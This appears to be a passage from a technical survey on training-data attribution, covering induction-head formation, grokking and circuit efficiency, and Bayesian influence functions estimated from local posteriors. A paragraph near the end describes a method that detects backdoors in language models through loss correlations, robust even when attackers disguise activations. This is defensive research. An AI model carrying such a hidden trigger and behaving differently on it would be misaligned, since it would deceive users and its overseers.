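Copying from context is a high-order pattern that bigram counts may not capture, much as pairs of bits don't reveal the parity of a longer string. If every document in a corpus repeats its own randomly chosen pair of tokens, no pair is common across the corpus, but within a document the pair's first occurrence predicts its second. An induction head uses this relation among the four tokens in the two occurrences. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) explains that text generated from fixed bigram probabilities often lacks the consistent repetition that would lead an induction head to form, while pairs like "Avada Kedavra" provide that repetition.

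In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested which properties of training data encourage learning from context. Each training sequence had eight labelled handwritten characters and a ninth for the model to label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character's class had already appeared three times. Because labels were fixed throughout training, a model could answer these sequences either by using the context or by memorising the labels. The researchers then tested the models on new characters with randomly assigned labels, where only the context could help.

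Burstier sequences and more classes, up to 12,800, improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Both burstiness and a large number of rare classes were necessary for in-context learning. Models did well at both in-context learning and memorisation when class frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of about 1, as word frequencies roughly do. Recurrent networks trained on the same data never rose above chance at in-context learning, so the data alone were not sufficient. Chan and colleagues measured behaviour and did not check for induction heads.

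Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider measured the heads directly in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They found that the number of updates $U$ before induction heads begin to form depends on the batch size $B$ (texts per update) and the context size $C$ (tokens per text):

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 128 texts per update, it gives about 1,300 updates but 170 million tokens. The predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

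For Pythia, which was trained on 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula gives about step 390 at every model size. This falls within the windows in which Chen, Luo and Pan saw induction heads form in the 31M, 70M and 160M models, but the window for their 14M model did not begin until step 1,000. The formula may not hold for models that small.

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with the same batch size and context size but varied the share of passages with repeated bigrams in the data. The heads began to form at about the same time but strengthened at different rates. This is compatible with the delays that Chen, Luo and Pan found when they deleted repetitive texts, since a head that strengthens more slowly takes longer to reach any given score.

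To find out when the heads form at all, they trained 60 small models on text sampled from natural bigram frequencies with controlled amounts of repetition. Frequency, $p_F$, is how often a token recurs after an earlier occurrence. Reliability, $p_R$, is the probability that the same token follows it again. The fitted boundary between models with and without induction heads was

$$p_R = 0.156\, p_F^{-0.378}.$$

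For induction heads to form, reliability must be about 0.37 if tokens recur 10% of the time, and about 0.89 if they recur 1% of the time. The total number of repeated pairs is therefore not enough to predict whether induction heads form. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produced them, but a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 did not, although both give the same number of repeated pairs.

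Judged by the prefix-matching score, induction heads also failed to form in fully artificial text unless each token depended on the one before it. Power-law frequencies and categories of similar tokens mattered only near the boundary.

### Attribution to a property of the dataset

These studies attribute a stage of learning to a property of the whole dataset, whereas an influence function assigns a score to each example. Removing one document from a large corpus barely changes its bigram frequencies, and two corpora with no sentence in common could have nearly the same frequencies. The Gaussian copy of CIFAR-10 contained none of the real photographs, yet for about 50 steps a network trained on it was as accurate as one trained on the real photographs, so no particular photograph was necessary for that part of learning.

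The causal evidence also varies in strength. Refinetti, Chan, Aoyama and their colleagues changed the training data, while Belrose, Michaelov, Hoogland and their colleagues measured models trained on ordinary data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes controlled changes to training data as the strongest evidence, but notes that researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost. The 60 models used to establish the boundary for induction heads, for example, had only two layers and about 50 million parameters each.

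Individual examples can still matter when a statistic is concentrated in them, as repetition is in the XML files that affect induction heads. A dataset-level explanation can't rank those files or show whether a file that helps at one stage of training hurts at the next.

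## When does training data favour a generalizing circuit over a memorizing one?

A network can fit its training data with a memorizing circuit, which stores the answer to each example separately, or a generalizing circuit, which computes a rule that also works on examples outside the training set. Most research on which circuit a network learns has studied grokking, in which a network becomes perfect on its training examples long before it does well on held-out examples.

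Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as addition modulo a prime, where totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. Each number was represented by an unrelated symbol, so the networks had no information about order or size. For division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data, training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly changed for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level.

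The delay before a model generalizes depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, 1% less training data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. In *ILDR* (2026), test accuracy rose at step 15,800 with 20% of the data, at step 3,800 with 30%, and at about step 3,000 with 40% or 50%.

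### The circuit forms before test accuracy rises

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm inside a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The attention and MLP layers combine the angles of the two inputs into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$. The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

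$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $\alpha_k$ are fitted constants. For $100 + 20$, the correct answer is 7. There $a+b-c = 113$, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. At wrong answers the cosines disagree and partly cancel. The network used five values of $k$. Removing any one of these frequencies from its output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

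Because the researchers knew the circuit, they could track it through training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, and it falls as the circuit forms. Excluded loss is the training loss when those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit instead of memorized answers.

| Epochs | Training loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
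|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Low | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

The circuit was therefore forming for about 8,000 epochs before test accuracy improved. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, removed the memorized answers that were still interfering. Both measures use the frequencies of the finished circuit, so researchers can compute them only in retrospect, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when test accuracy would jump.

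### Why more data makes memorizing costlier

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the network gives up a solution that already fits the training data. With weight decay of strength $\alpha$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

When training penalizes large weights and two circuits produce equally large logits for the correct answers, the circuit that needs smaller weights has the lower total loss. Varma and colleagues call it the more efficient circuit. In their account, grokking occurs when a generalizing circuit is more efficient than a memorizing one but takes longer to learn. The network memorizes first, then gradually shifts weight to the generalizing circuit because this reduces the penalty. They tested this reasoning in a simulation with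 two ready-made circuits. When both circuits learned at the same speed, generalization was no longer delayed, and when the generalizing circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell.

Efficiency depends on the data because each new example gives the memorizing circuit another answer to store, whereas the generalizing circuit already produces that answer. Varma and colleagues don't commit to a formula, but a linear cost is enough to show the consequence. Suppose that memorizing needs $m$ units of weight for each of $D$ examples and that the general rule needs $g$ units in total. The costs are equal when

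$$mD = g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{g}{m}.$$

With $m = 0.02$ and $g = 30$, the critical dataset size is 1,500. Memorizing 1,000 examples incurs a penalty of 20, which is below the rule's 30, while memorizing 3,000 incurs a penalty of 60. Stronger weight decay raises the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it should change the speed of the transition but not the critical size.

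### Taking data away again

To test the premise about weight size, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize, and others on datasets so large that the trigonometric circuit produced nearly all of the output. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, while the generalizing networks needed weights of about the same size. Results varied widely between random seeds, and at the extremes a memorizing network could reach the same logits with smaller weights than a generalizing one.

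The more surprising prediction is that a network should forget the rule if its dataset shrinks below the critical size. To test this, researchers trained networks on all the sums until they made no errors, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, even though no training example contradicted the rule. Accuracy at each subset size was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. Many of nine other tasks gave similar results.

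Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 sums each. At least six runs finished with partial test accuracy, such as 83%. Others stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before reaching 100%.

The critical size is less definite than the formula suggests, and Varma and colleagues themselves call it "an oversimplified concept". A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 sums, but networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The outcome therefore depends on where training starts as well as on the dataset.

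The amount of training data needed to generalize also varies with the task. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that networks needed 5–10% of the possible inputs on tasks modulo 7 or 9, but 20–40% on two tasks modulo 10. The paper attributes this to the number of possible answers. An increase from 9 to 10 answers seems a small difference to explain such a gap, though the number of answers also mattered on a set of inputs a tenth the size.

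### Composition matters as well as size

In modular addition, each new sum in the training data increases how much a memorizing circuit has to store, but not how much a circuit that has learned the rule has to store. Other kinds of data can increase both. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers on two types of artificial facts. Atomic facts are statements such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964", and inferred facts combine two of them, as in "Barack's wife is born in 1964". They then tested whether the transformers could complete inferred facts that were not in the training set.

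With 7.2 inferred facts for each atomic fact, the model had fitted its training data by about step 14,000. Its test accuracy was at most 9.2% up to that point and approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. With 18 inferred facts per atomic fact, test accuracy reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting the training data. But when Wang and colleagues fixed the ratio at 9 and enlarged the dataset by adding entities, the gap between the training and test curves, measured in epochs, hardly changed.

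They explain this by counting the facts that each circuit has to store. Let there be $A$ atomic facts and $\phi A$ inferred ones. A memorizing circuit stores all $(1+\phi)A$ of them. The generalizing circuit they found looks up the first fact in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, or $2A$. The ratio of the two costs is at least

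$$\frac{(1+\phi)A}{2A} = \frac{1+\phi}{2},$$

which is 4.1 for $\phi = 7.2$ and 9.5 for $\phi = 18$. The number of atomic facts cancels, so a larger dataset with the same ratio gives neither circuit an advantage. Wang and colleagues conclude that grokking depends on a critical distribution of data rather than a critical size. This corrects the claim about size but keeps the efficiency argument behind it.

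The training data also determined what the generalizing circuit could do. Wang and colleagues included some atomic facts in training only on their own. The model did not learn to combine these facts, even after 2 million steps, because training had never required it to store a second copy of them in its upper layers.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, held the number of examples fixed and changed the kind of sentence. Their models turned statements into questions, and the training questions were compatible with two rules: move the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or move the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). The rules differ for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the linear rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" (Networks that check whether brackets match can face a similar choice between two algorithms.)

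The models also had to copy statements, and the rule they learned depended on which statements these were. The models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when all of the copied statements had a clause embedded in the middle, as "who doesn't sing" is here, but none of 50 random seeds produced that rule when no copied statements had one. Accuracy on questions like those in training was 100% in every case.

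Qin and colleagues then varied the number of distinct sentence structures among 50,000 copied statements with embedded clauses. With fewer than 5 structures, the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, accuracy on unfamiliar questions fluctuated during training and differed between seeds. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. When 99% of the copied statements had no embedded clauses, more variety in the remaining 1% led the models to settle on the linear rule instead. Variety therefore made the models more likely to learn a general rule, and the most common type of sentence determined which rule they learned.

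### Rival accounts of the delay

The main difficulty for the efficiency account is that networks can grok without weight decay, as in the million-step run by Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits, much as weight decay does.

One alternative explanation is that the size of the weights is the direct cause. In Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's *Omnigrok* (2022), training loss is low for any sufficiently large weight norm, while test loss is low only in an intermediate range. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data immediately and then take a long time to shrink into that range. Data matter here because they change the shape of the training loss. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) treats each example as a constraint that rules out some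 weights. As the dataset grows, the weights that fit the training data overlap more with those that fit the validation data, and the delay before generalization disappears.

The evidence on weight norm is mixed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width generalized at similar norms, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the norm at chosen levels and found that the level controlled the delay before generalization. But *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points to networks that grokked while their norm was increasing, so the norm doesn't have to fall for a network to generalize. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that the size of each update relative to the weights matters more than the norm alone.

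Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to slow feature learning. Their network first fits the training data using its initial features, and only later changes them. In this account, the relevant property of the data is how well the initial features suit the function to be learned. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking this way without regularization, although *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) found the interpretation harder to apply to transformers, where other training settings can produce the same effects. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed the delay in linear regression, which doesn't involve a neural network, and could induce it on algorithmic tasks by adding irrelevant input dimensions.

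Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small transformers took to learn modular division and how long they took to memorize random labels with the same information content. If $f$ is the fraction of a model's storage capacity that the labels would fill, the memorizing time in epochs was approximately

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f}.$$

This gives 37 epochs for $f = 0.1$ and about 340 for $f = 0.3$. More data therefore slows memorizing, and if generalizing takes less time than memorizing, there is no delay. Consistent grokking began near the model size at which the two times were equal, though with a systematic offset. The fitted curves predicted that no model size would produce consistent grokking for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the tested sizes showed a delay in all ten runs. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context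 learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar threshold, where greater task variety slows memorizing but barely affects how long the generalizing circuit takes to form.

These accounts are partly compatible, because how long each circuit takes to learn can determine whether generalization is delayed, while efficiency determines which circuit remains. The best support for the efficiency account comes from the experiments that removed training data, because an account of the delay alone doesn't explain why a network that has already generalized would return to memorizing.

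### Does it happen in language-model pretraining?

Unlike the models in these experiments, a language model in pretraining sees most of its text only about once, so it has little opportunity to memorize every example first. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concluded that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports a local version of grokking in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, or experts. The study compared the loss on groups of training texts with accuracy on related benchmark questions at ten checkpoints. Accuracy rose after the loss had levelled off, and the delay differed for each group. Meanwhile, the routes that different texts took through the experts became more alike.

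In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so pretraining may not be the only cause of the improvement. They also object that Li and colleagues defined grokking by training loss, without a validation set. A further problem is that Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became consistently correct, so the grouping itself produces part of the sharp rise in each group's accuracy.

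Muckatira and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and checked whether the phrase containing that detail appeared word for word in the model's training text. In models with 35 to 130 million parameters, accuracy generally reached 80% sooner on pairs whose phrase had appeared. In the main model, the lag for pairs whose phrase had not appeared was significant for five of the six grammatical phenomena that met their criteria, and there was no lag for the sixth. Randomly splitting the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced lags as long. However, phrases that occur in the training text may also contain more common words, which would make them easier even if the model had never seen the phrases themselves. Retraining without the phrases would separate the two explanations.

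The best evidence that dataset size matters in language models comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on datasets of increasing size and found that memorization grew until it filled the model's capacity, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With still more data, the models memorized less and generalized more. Because the study compares models trained on different datasets rather than early and late checkpoints of one run, it supports a threshold in dataset size more than a long delay before generalization.

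### Why scores for single examples miss a threshold

Data attribution usually assumes that a small part of the training set is responsible for a given behaviour, which *LMD3* (2024) calls the "data attribution hypothesis". This assumption fails when there is a critical dataset size. In the linear example, a network trained on 3,000 sums needs 60 units to memorize them and 30 for the rule. Removing any one sum only lowers the 60 to 59.98, so each sum has almost no individual effect on which circuit the network ends up with, but removing any 1,600 makes it memorize instead. With 1,501 sums, removing any two would be enough.

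As with near-identical documents, adding up individual scores can't reproduce this. The linear datamodeling score wouldn't reveal the failure, because its subsets are all the same size. The same problem arises with composition, because a sentence adds to the variety that Qin and colleagues measured only if the dataset lacks its structure.

Following the whole training run doesn't remove the difficulty. ExPLAIND, a method from Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, splits a network's final output into contributions from each training example $x_k$ at each step $s$, and a separate contribution from weight decay:

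$$f_{\text{final}}(x) = f_{\text{initial}}(x) - \sum_k \sum_s \psi_s(x_k, x) - \sum_s \psi_s^{\text{decay}}(x).$$

A fine enough calculation reproduced every prediction of a transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. It also showed that, late in training, the embeddings and final layers aligned with computations that had formed after memorization. But the terms describe only the actual training run, so they don't show what would have happened with half the data. If Varma and colleagues are right, weight decay drives the switch from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. Weight decay's contribution is in the last sum, which isn't attributed to any training example, but the dataset as a whole still determines which circuit weight decay favours.

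Scores can nevertheless pick out large groups that matter. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to rank Wikipedia sentences by their effect on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they left out the sentences that contained the construction itself, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained. Accuracy always fell further than when they removed similar random sentences, by a median of about 12 percentage points. The largest drops were generally for phenomena that the original models had not learned robustly. This fits the idea that sentences matter most when a model is close to a threshold, but a weakly learned ability may simply be easier to disrupt.

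## How can influence be estimated from a local posterior?

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) estimates influence by sampling many sets of weights near a trained network and measuring which losses rise and fall together. This avoids inverting the network's Hessian, which generally has no inverse because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

The data 1, 2 and 6 show the problem if we write the fitted mean as a product of two weights, $\theta = ab$. Every pair with $ab = 3$ now fits equally well. At $a = 1$, $b = 3$, the Hessian of the summed loss is

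$$H = 3\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 27 & 9 \\ 9 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's determinant is $27 \cdot 3 - 9 \cdot 9 = 0$, so it has no inverse. Moving along the curve $ab = 3$ doesn't change the loss, and more data wouldn't change that. The weights in a network's layers multiply in a similar way.

Damping makes the matrix invertible, but the influence estimate then depends on which of the equivalent solutions training found. With a damping of 3 on the summed loss, the estimated influence of the 6 on the fitted mean is 0.91 at $(1, 3)$ and 0.86 at $(\sqrt3, \sqrt3)$, although both pairs give the same function.

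### Volume and the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, is the statistics of models like this. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call a model singular if different weights can give the same predictions or if its Fisher information matrix (the expected curvature of the loss) has flat directions. Instead of curvature, the theory uses volume. Take all the weights near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

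$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

up to a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

The LLC is 1 for the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, an ordinary bowl, and 1/4 for $w_1^2 w_2^4$, a flatter valley. Making the loss tolerance 16 times stricter shrinks the volume of weights within it to a sixteenth in the bowl but only to half in the valley. Specifying a point precisely enough therefore takes less information in the valley, which is why a lower LLC means a simpler solution. The LLC is half the number of weights in a model without flat directions, but it can be much lower in a singular model.

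The LLC also determines how much probability a Bayesian learner gives to the region around a solution. After $n$ samples, the negative logarithm of that probability is, up to a constant and smaller terms, $nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$, where $L_n$ is the average training loss and $\lambda$ is the LLC. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues compared this sum for two solutions to argue that a simple shortcut can be more probable than a solution with lower loss until there is enough data.

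To estimate the LLC of one trained network $w^*$, Lau and colleagues defined a local posterior, a probability distribution over the weights around it:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta\, L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution avoids weights with a higher loss. The localization strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly it is tied to $w^*$. Their estimate of the LLC is the average rise in loss under this distribution, multiplied by $n\beta$:

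$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

For the one-weight version of the three-point example, this gives exactly 1/2 when $\gamma = 0$, the correct value for one weight. With $n\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 3$ it gives 1/4, so a strong tie to $w^*$ makes the model look simpler than it is.

### Influence as a covariance

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025, revised 2026), Kreer, Wu and colleagues used the same distribution to measure influence. They ask how the average of a measured quantity $f$ over the posterior changes when a training example gets more weight, whereas the classical approach asks how the best model weights change.

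Let $p(w)$ be the posterior at $\beta = 1$ and $\ell(w)$ the loss on example $z$. Adding $s$ extra copies of $z$ multiplies the posterior by $e^{-s\ell(w)}$, so the new average is

$$\mathbb{E}_s[f] = \frac{\int f(w)\, e^{-s\ell(w)}\, p(w)\, dw}{\int e^{-s\ell(w)}\, p(w)\, dw}.$$

Differentiating with the quotient rule and setting $s = 0$ gives

$$\text{BIF}(z, f) = -\mathbb{E}[f\ell] + \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] = -\text{Cov}(\ell, f).$$

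At other temperatures the derivative has an extra factor of $\beta$, which is the same for every example and doesn't affect their ranking. If $f$ is the loss on a query and tends to rise and fall with the loss on a training example, the covariance is positive, the influence is negative, and the example helps reduce the query loss.

Statisticians already knew this formula. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (2023) credits Giordano and Broderick with a closely related use of it, the "Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife", which they describe in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (2023). *poscosea* (2026) starts from the same construction, a posterior with an adjustable weight on each observation. Kreer and colleagues contributed the local version for a single trained network and a way to compute it for large models.

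For the data 1, 2 and 6, with one weight, $\beta = 1$ and no localization, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1/3. Write $u = \theta - 3$. The loss on the 6 is $(u-3)^2/2 = u^2/2 - 3u + 4.5$. The $u^2$ term has no covariance with $\theta$ because the distribution is symmetric, so

$$\text{BIF} = -\text{Cov}(-3u,\, u) = 3 \cdot \tfrac13 = +1,$$

the same as the classical influence per copy. With a localization strength of 3 the variance falls to 1/6 and the BIF to 0.5. The damped influence function also gives 0.5 when the damping on the average loss is 1, which is the same as 3 on the summed loss.

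The match is general to first order. If the posterior is approximately a normal distribution, its covariance matrix at $\beta = 1$ is $(H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, with $H$ the Hessian of the summed loss, and the largest term of the BIF is

$$-\nabla f^\top (H + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell,$$

which is the damped influence function. The next term depends on how the two functions curve. For the loss on a test point at 5, the classical influence of an extra 6 is $-2$, but without localization the BIF is $-2 - \tfrac{1}{18}$. The extra $-\tfrac{1}{18}$ is there because another data point also narrows the posterior, which lowers the average loss slightly wherever the test point lies.

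The normal approximation fails in a neural network, but the covariance still exists. How much information the covariance adds to the damped formula depends on how far the samples spread. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) sampled around seven attention heads and MLPs at six checkpoints, and compared the LLC estimate with one that assumes a quadratic loss. The two agreed to within 1.2% everywhere at the smallest of three radii, and differed most at the largest radius and moderate temperatures. A BIF computed from very tightly localized samples may therefore provide little information beyond what a good damped influence function provides.

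The definition doesn't require a loss minimum, so it also applies in the middle of training, where *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses it.

### Sampling the weights

Kreer and colleagues drew their samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point.

1. Start from the trained weights $w^*$.
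2. Run every candidate training example and every query through the network, and record each loss.
3. Take a random batch of $m$ training examples and update the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_k(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\Big) + \text{noise},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the noise on each weight has variance $\eta$.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times, sometimes discarding the early draws. Then start again from $w^*$ with fresh noise, to get several independent chains.
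5. For each example and query, calculate the covariance of their recorded losses over all the draws, and reverse the sign.

In the three-point example, suppose a sampler returned the means 2.4, 3 and 3.6. The losses on the point 6 would be 6.48, 4.5 and 2.88. The sample covariance between these losses and the sampled means is $-1.08$, so the estimated influence is $+1.08$, close to the exact value of 1.

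Only the sampler needs gradients, which it computes one batch at a time. The scores require only forward passes, so $f$ doesn't have to be differentiable. A researcher can also let only some weights vary. Most of the language-model experiments varied just the attention weights, which Grosse and colleagues had left out. Chen, Luo and Pan applied EK-FAC to the weight matrices of single heads, although Kreer and colleagues describe it as unable to cover attention layers. A related covariance, the susceptibility, measures how a chosen component responds to a shift in the data, and *Patterning* (2026) uses it to design training data.

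### Scores for single tokens, and correlations

A text's loss is a sum over its tokens, so the covariance between two texts is a sum over pairs of tokens. The influence of token $s$ in training text $i$ on token $s'$ in query $j$ is

$$-\text{Cov}(\ell_{i,s},\, \ell_{j,s'}).$$

The forward passes already produce all of these losses, so covering every pair of tokens takes no further passes. EK-FAC's usual token scores give the effect of each training token on the whole query. Splitting the query into tokens as well would take far more memory or a separate calculation for each one.

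Raw covariances tend to be larger for examples whose losses vary a lot, so Kreer and colleagues also used the correlation, which divides the covariance by both standard deviations. Correlations are easier to compare, but they don't show the size of the effect, so a high correlation doesn't mean that removing the example would change much. In the three-point example, the 6 has three times as much influence on the mean as the 2, in the opposite direction, but the correlations are nearly the same size, 0.99 and 0.93.

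In Pythia-2.8B, the highest correlations were between words and their translations ("She" and "elle"), numerals and their spellings ("3" and "three"), and words with related meanings ("objectives" and "goals"). The results for whole texts were less informative. For a query in which an AI assistant describes its objective function, neither the BIF nor EK-FAC picked out obviously related texts. The BIF's top texts mostly shared tokens with the query, such as full stops and forms of "service". There were only 400 texts to choose from, so there may have been no better match.

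Correlated losses can also indicate a shared mechanism. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) calculated such correlations for a network trained on more than one modular arithmetic task. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) cites this work as evidence that loss correlations show which inputs rely on which circuit. It uses the idea to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. Its method samples weights near those of the trained model and checks how closely the loss on a new input follows the losses on a small set of trusted inputs. On language models, the resulting score ranked a backdoored input as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time, even when the attacker had disguised the model's activations.

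The proposed explanation is that a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact has to rely on directions in weight space that barely affect the normal loss, so the loss on backdoored inputs varies separately from the loss on other inputs. This is good evidence that the correlations reflect mechanism, but it doesn't show where the mechanism came from, because the trusted inputs don't have to be training data.

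### Tests against retraining

The main retraining test used ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights, on CIFAR-10. Kreer and colleagues retrained it 100 times on random subsets of the data, compared the losses on 10,000 test images with each method's predictions, and repeated the experiment with five seeds. On the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the BIF did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on smaller datasets and slightly worse, within the margin of error, on larger ones. Both consistently beat TRAK and gradient similarity, which multiplies two gradients without correcting for curvature. TRAK usually averages over several trained models, but here it had only one.

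The scores varied greatly between seeds, but the BIF and EK-FAC scores were close within each seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions miss part of the true effect of the data. Noise between training runs probably contributed to the variation, since they trained only one model on each subset. They also calculate the LDS by ranking the queries within each retrained model and averaging over models, whereas the usual LDS ranks the retrained models for each query. The comparison between methods is still fair, but the numbers may not be comparable with those in other papers.

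The result for language was worse. That experiment fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia passages, again 100 times, and predicted the loss on 256 other passages.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF scored half as high as EK-FAC and also scored below gradient similarity, which does not account for the loss landscape. Its score of 0.110 was the best from a wide search over settings. The claim that the BIF matches the best existing methods therefore holds for a small image classifier, but not in the only retraining test on a language model.

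### What it costs

EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF on the image classifier. On the largest Pythia models tested, the BIF was about a hundred times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. The Pythia comparison scored 400 passages against 18 queries and measured only speed and memory use. Kreer and colleagues did not retrain models at that scale, so it is unknown whether the BIF's scores were accurate there.

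The difference comes mainly from EK-FAC's preparation. It has to estimate and decompose the curvature of every layer before it can score anything. This meant processing a million texts and, for Pythia-2.8B, storing 41 GiB of results. EK-FAC also ran with a memory-saving option that moves some of the work off the GPUs. It can reuse the preparation for any number of queries.

The BIF needs no preparation, but every candidate text must pass through the network at every draw. With the 2,000 draws used in the compute comparison, 400 texts take 800,000 forward passes. The million or so texts that Chen, Luo and Pan scored for an attention head in Pythia-14M would take about two billion. The BIF therefore suits a close study of a few hundred texts better than a search through a corpus. In their conference slides, Kreer and colleagues say it currently scales to 50 million tokens and models of about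 3 billion parameters, and they list what it can reveal about a model's internal structure as an open question.

### Can the samplers be trusted?

The covariance formula is exact only for samples from the local posterior. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the standard proofs for SGLD don't cover networks like these. The proofs limit how fast the gradient can grow with distance from a minimum, typically to a linear rate. In the two-weight example, the loss contains $a^2b^2$, so the gradient grows with the cube of the distance. For a linear network with $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$. When the gradient grows faster than linearly, the basic algorithm with full gradients can diverge.

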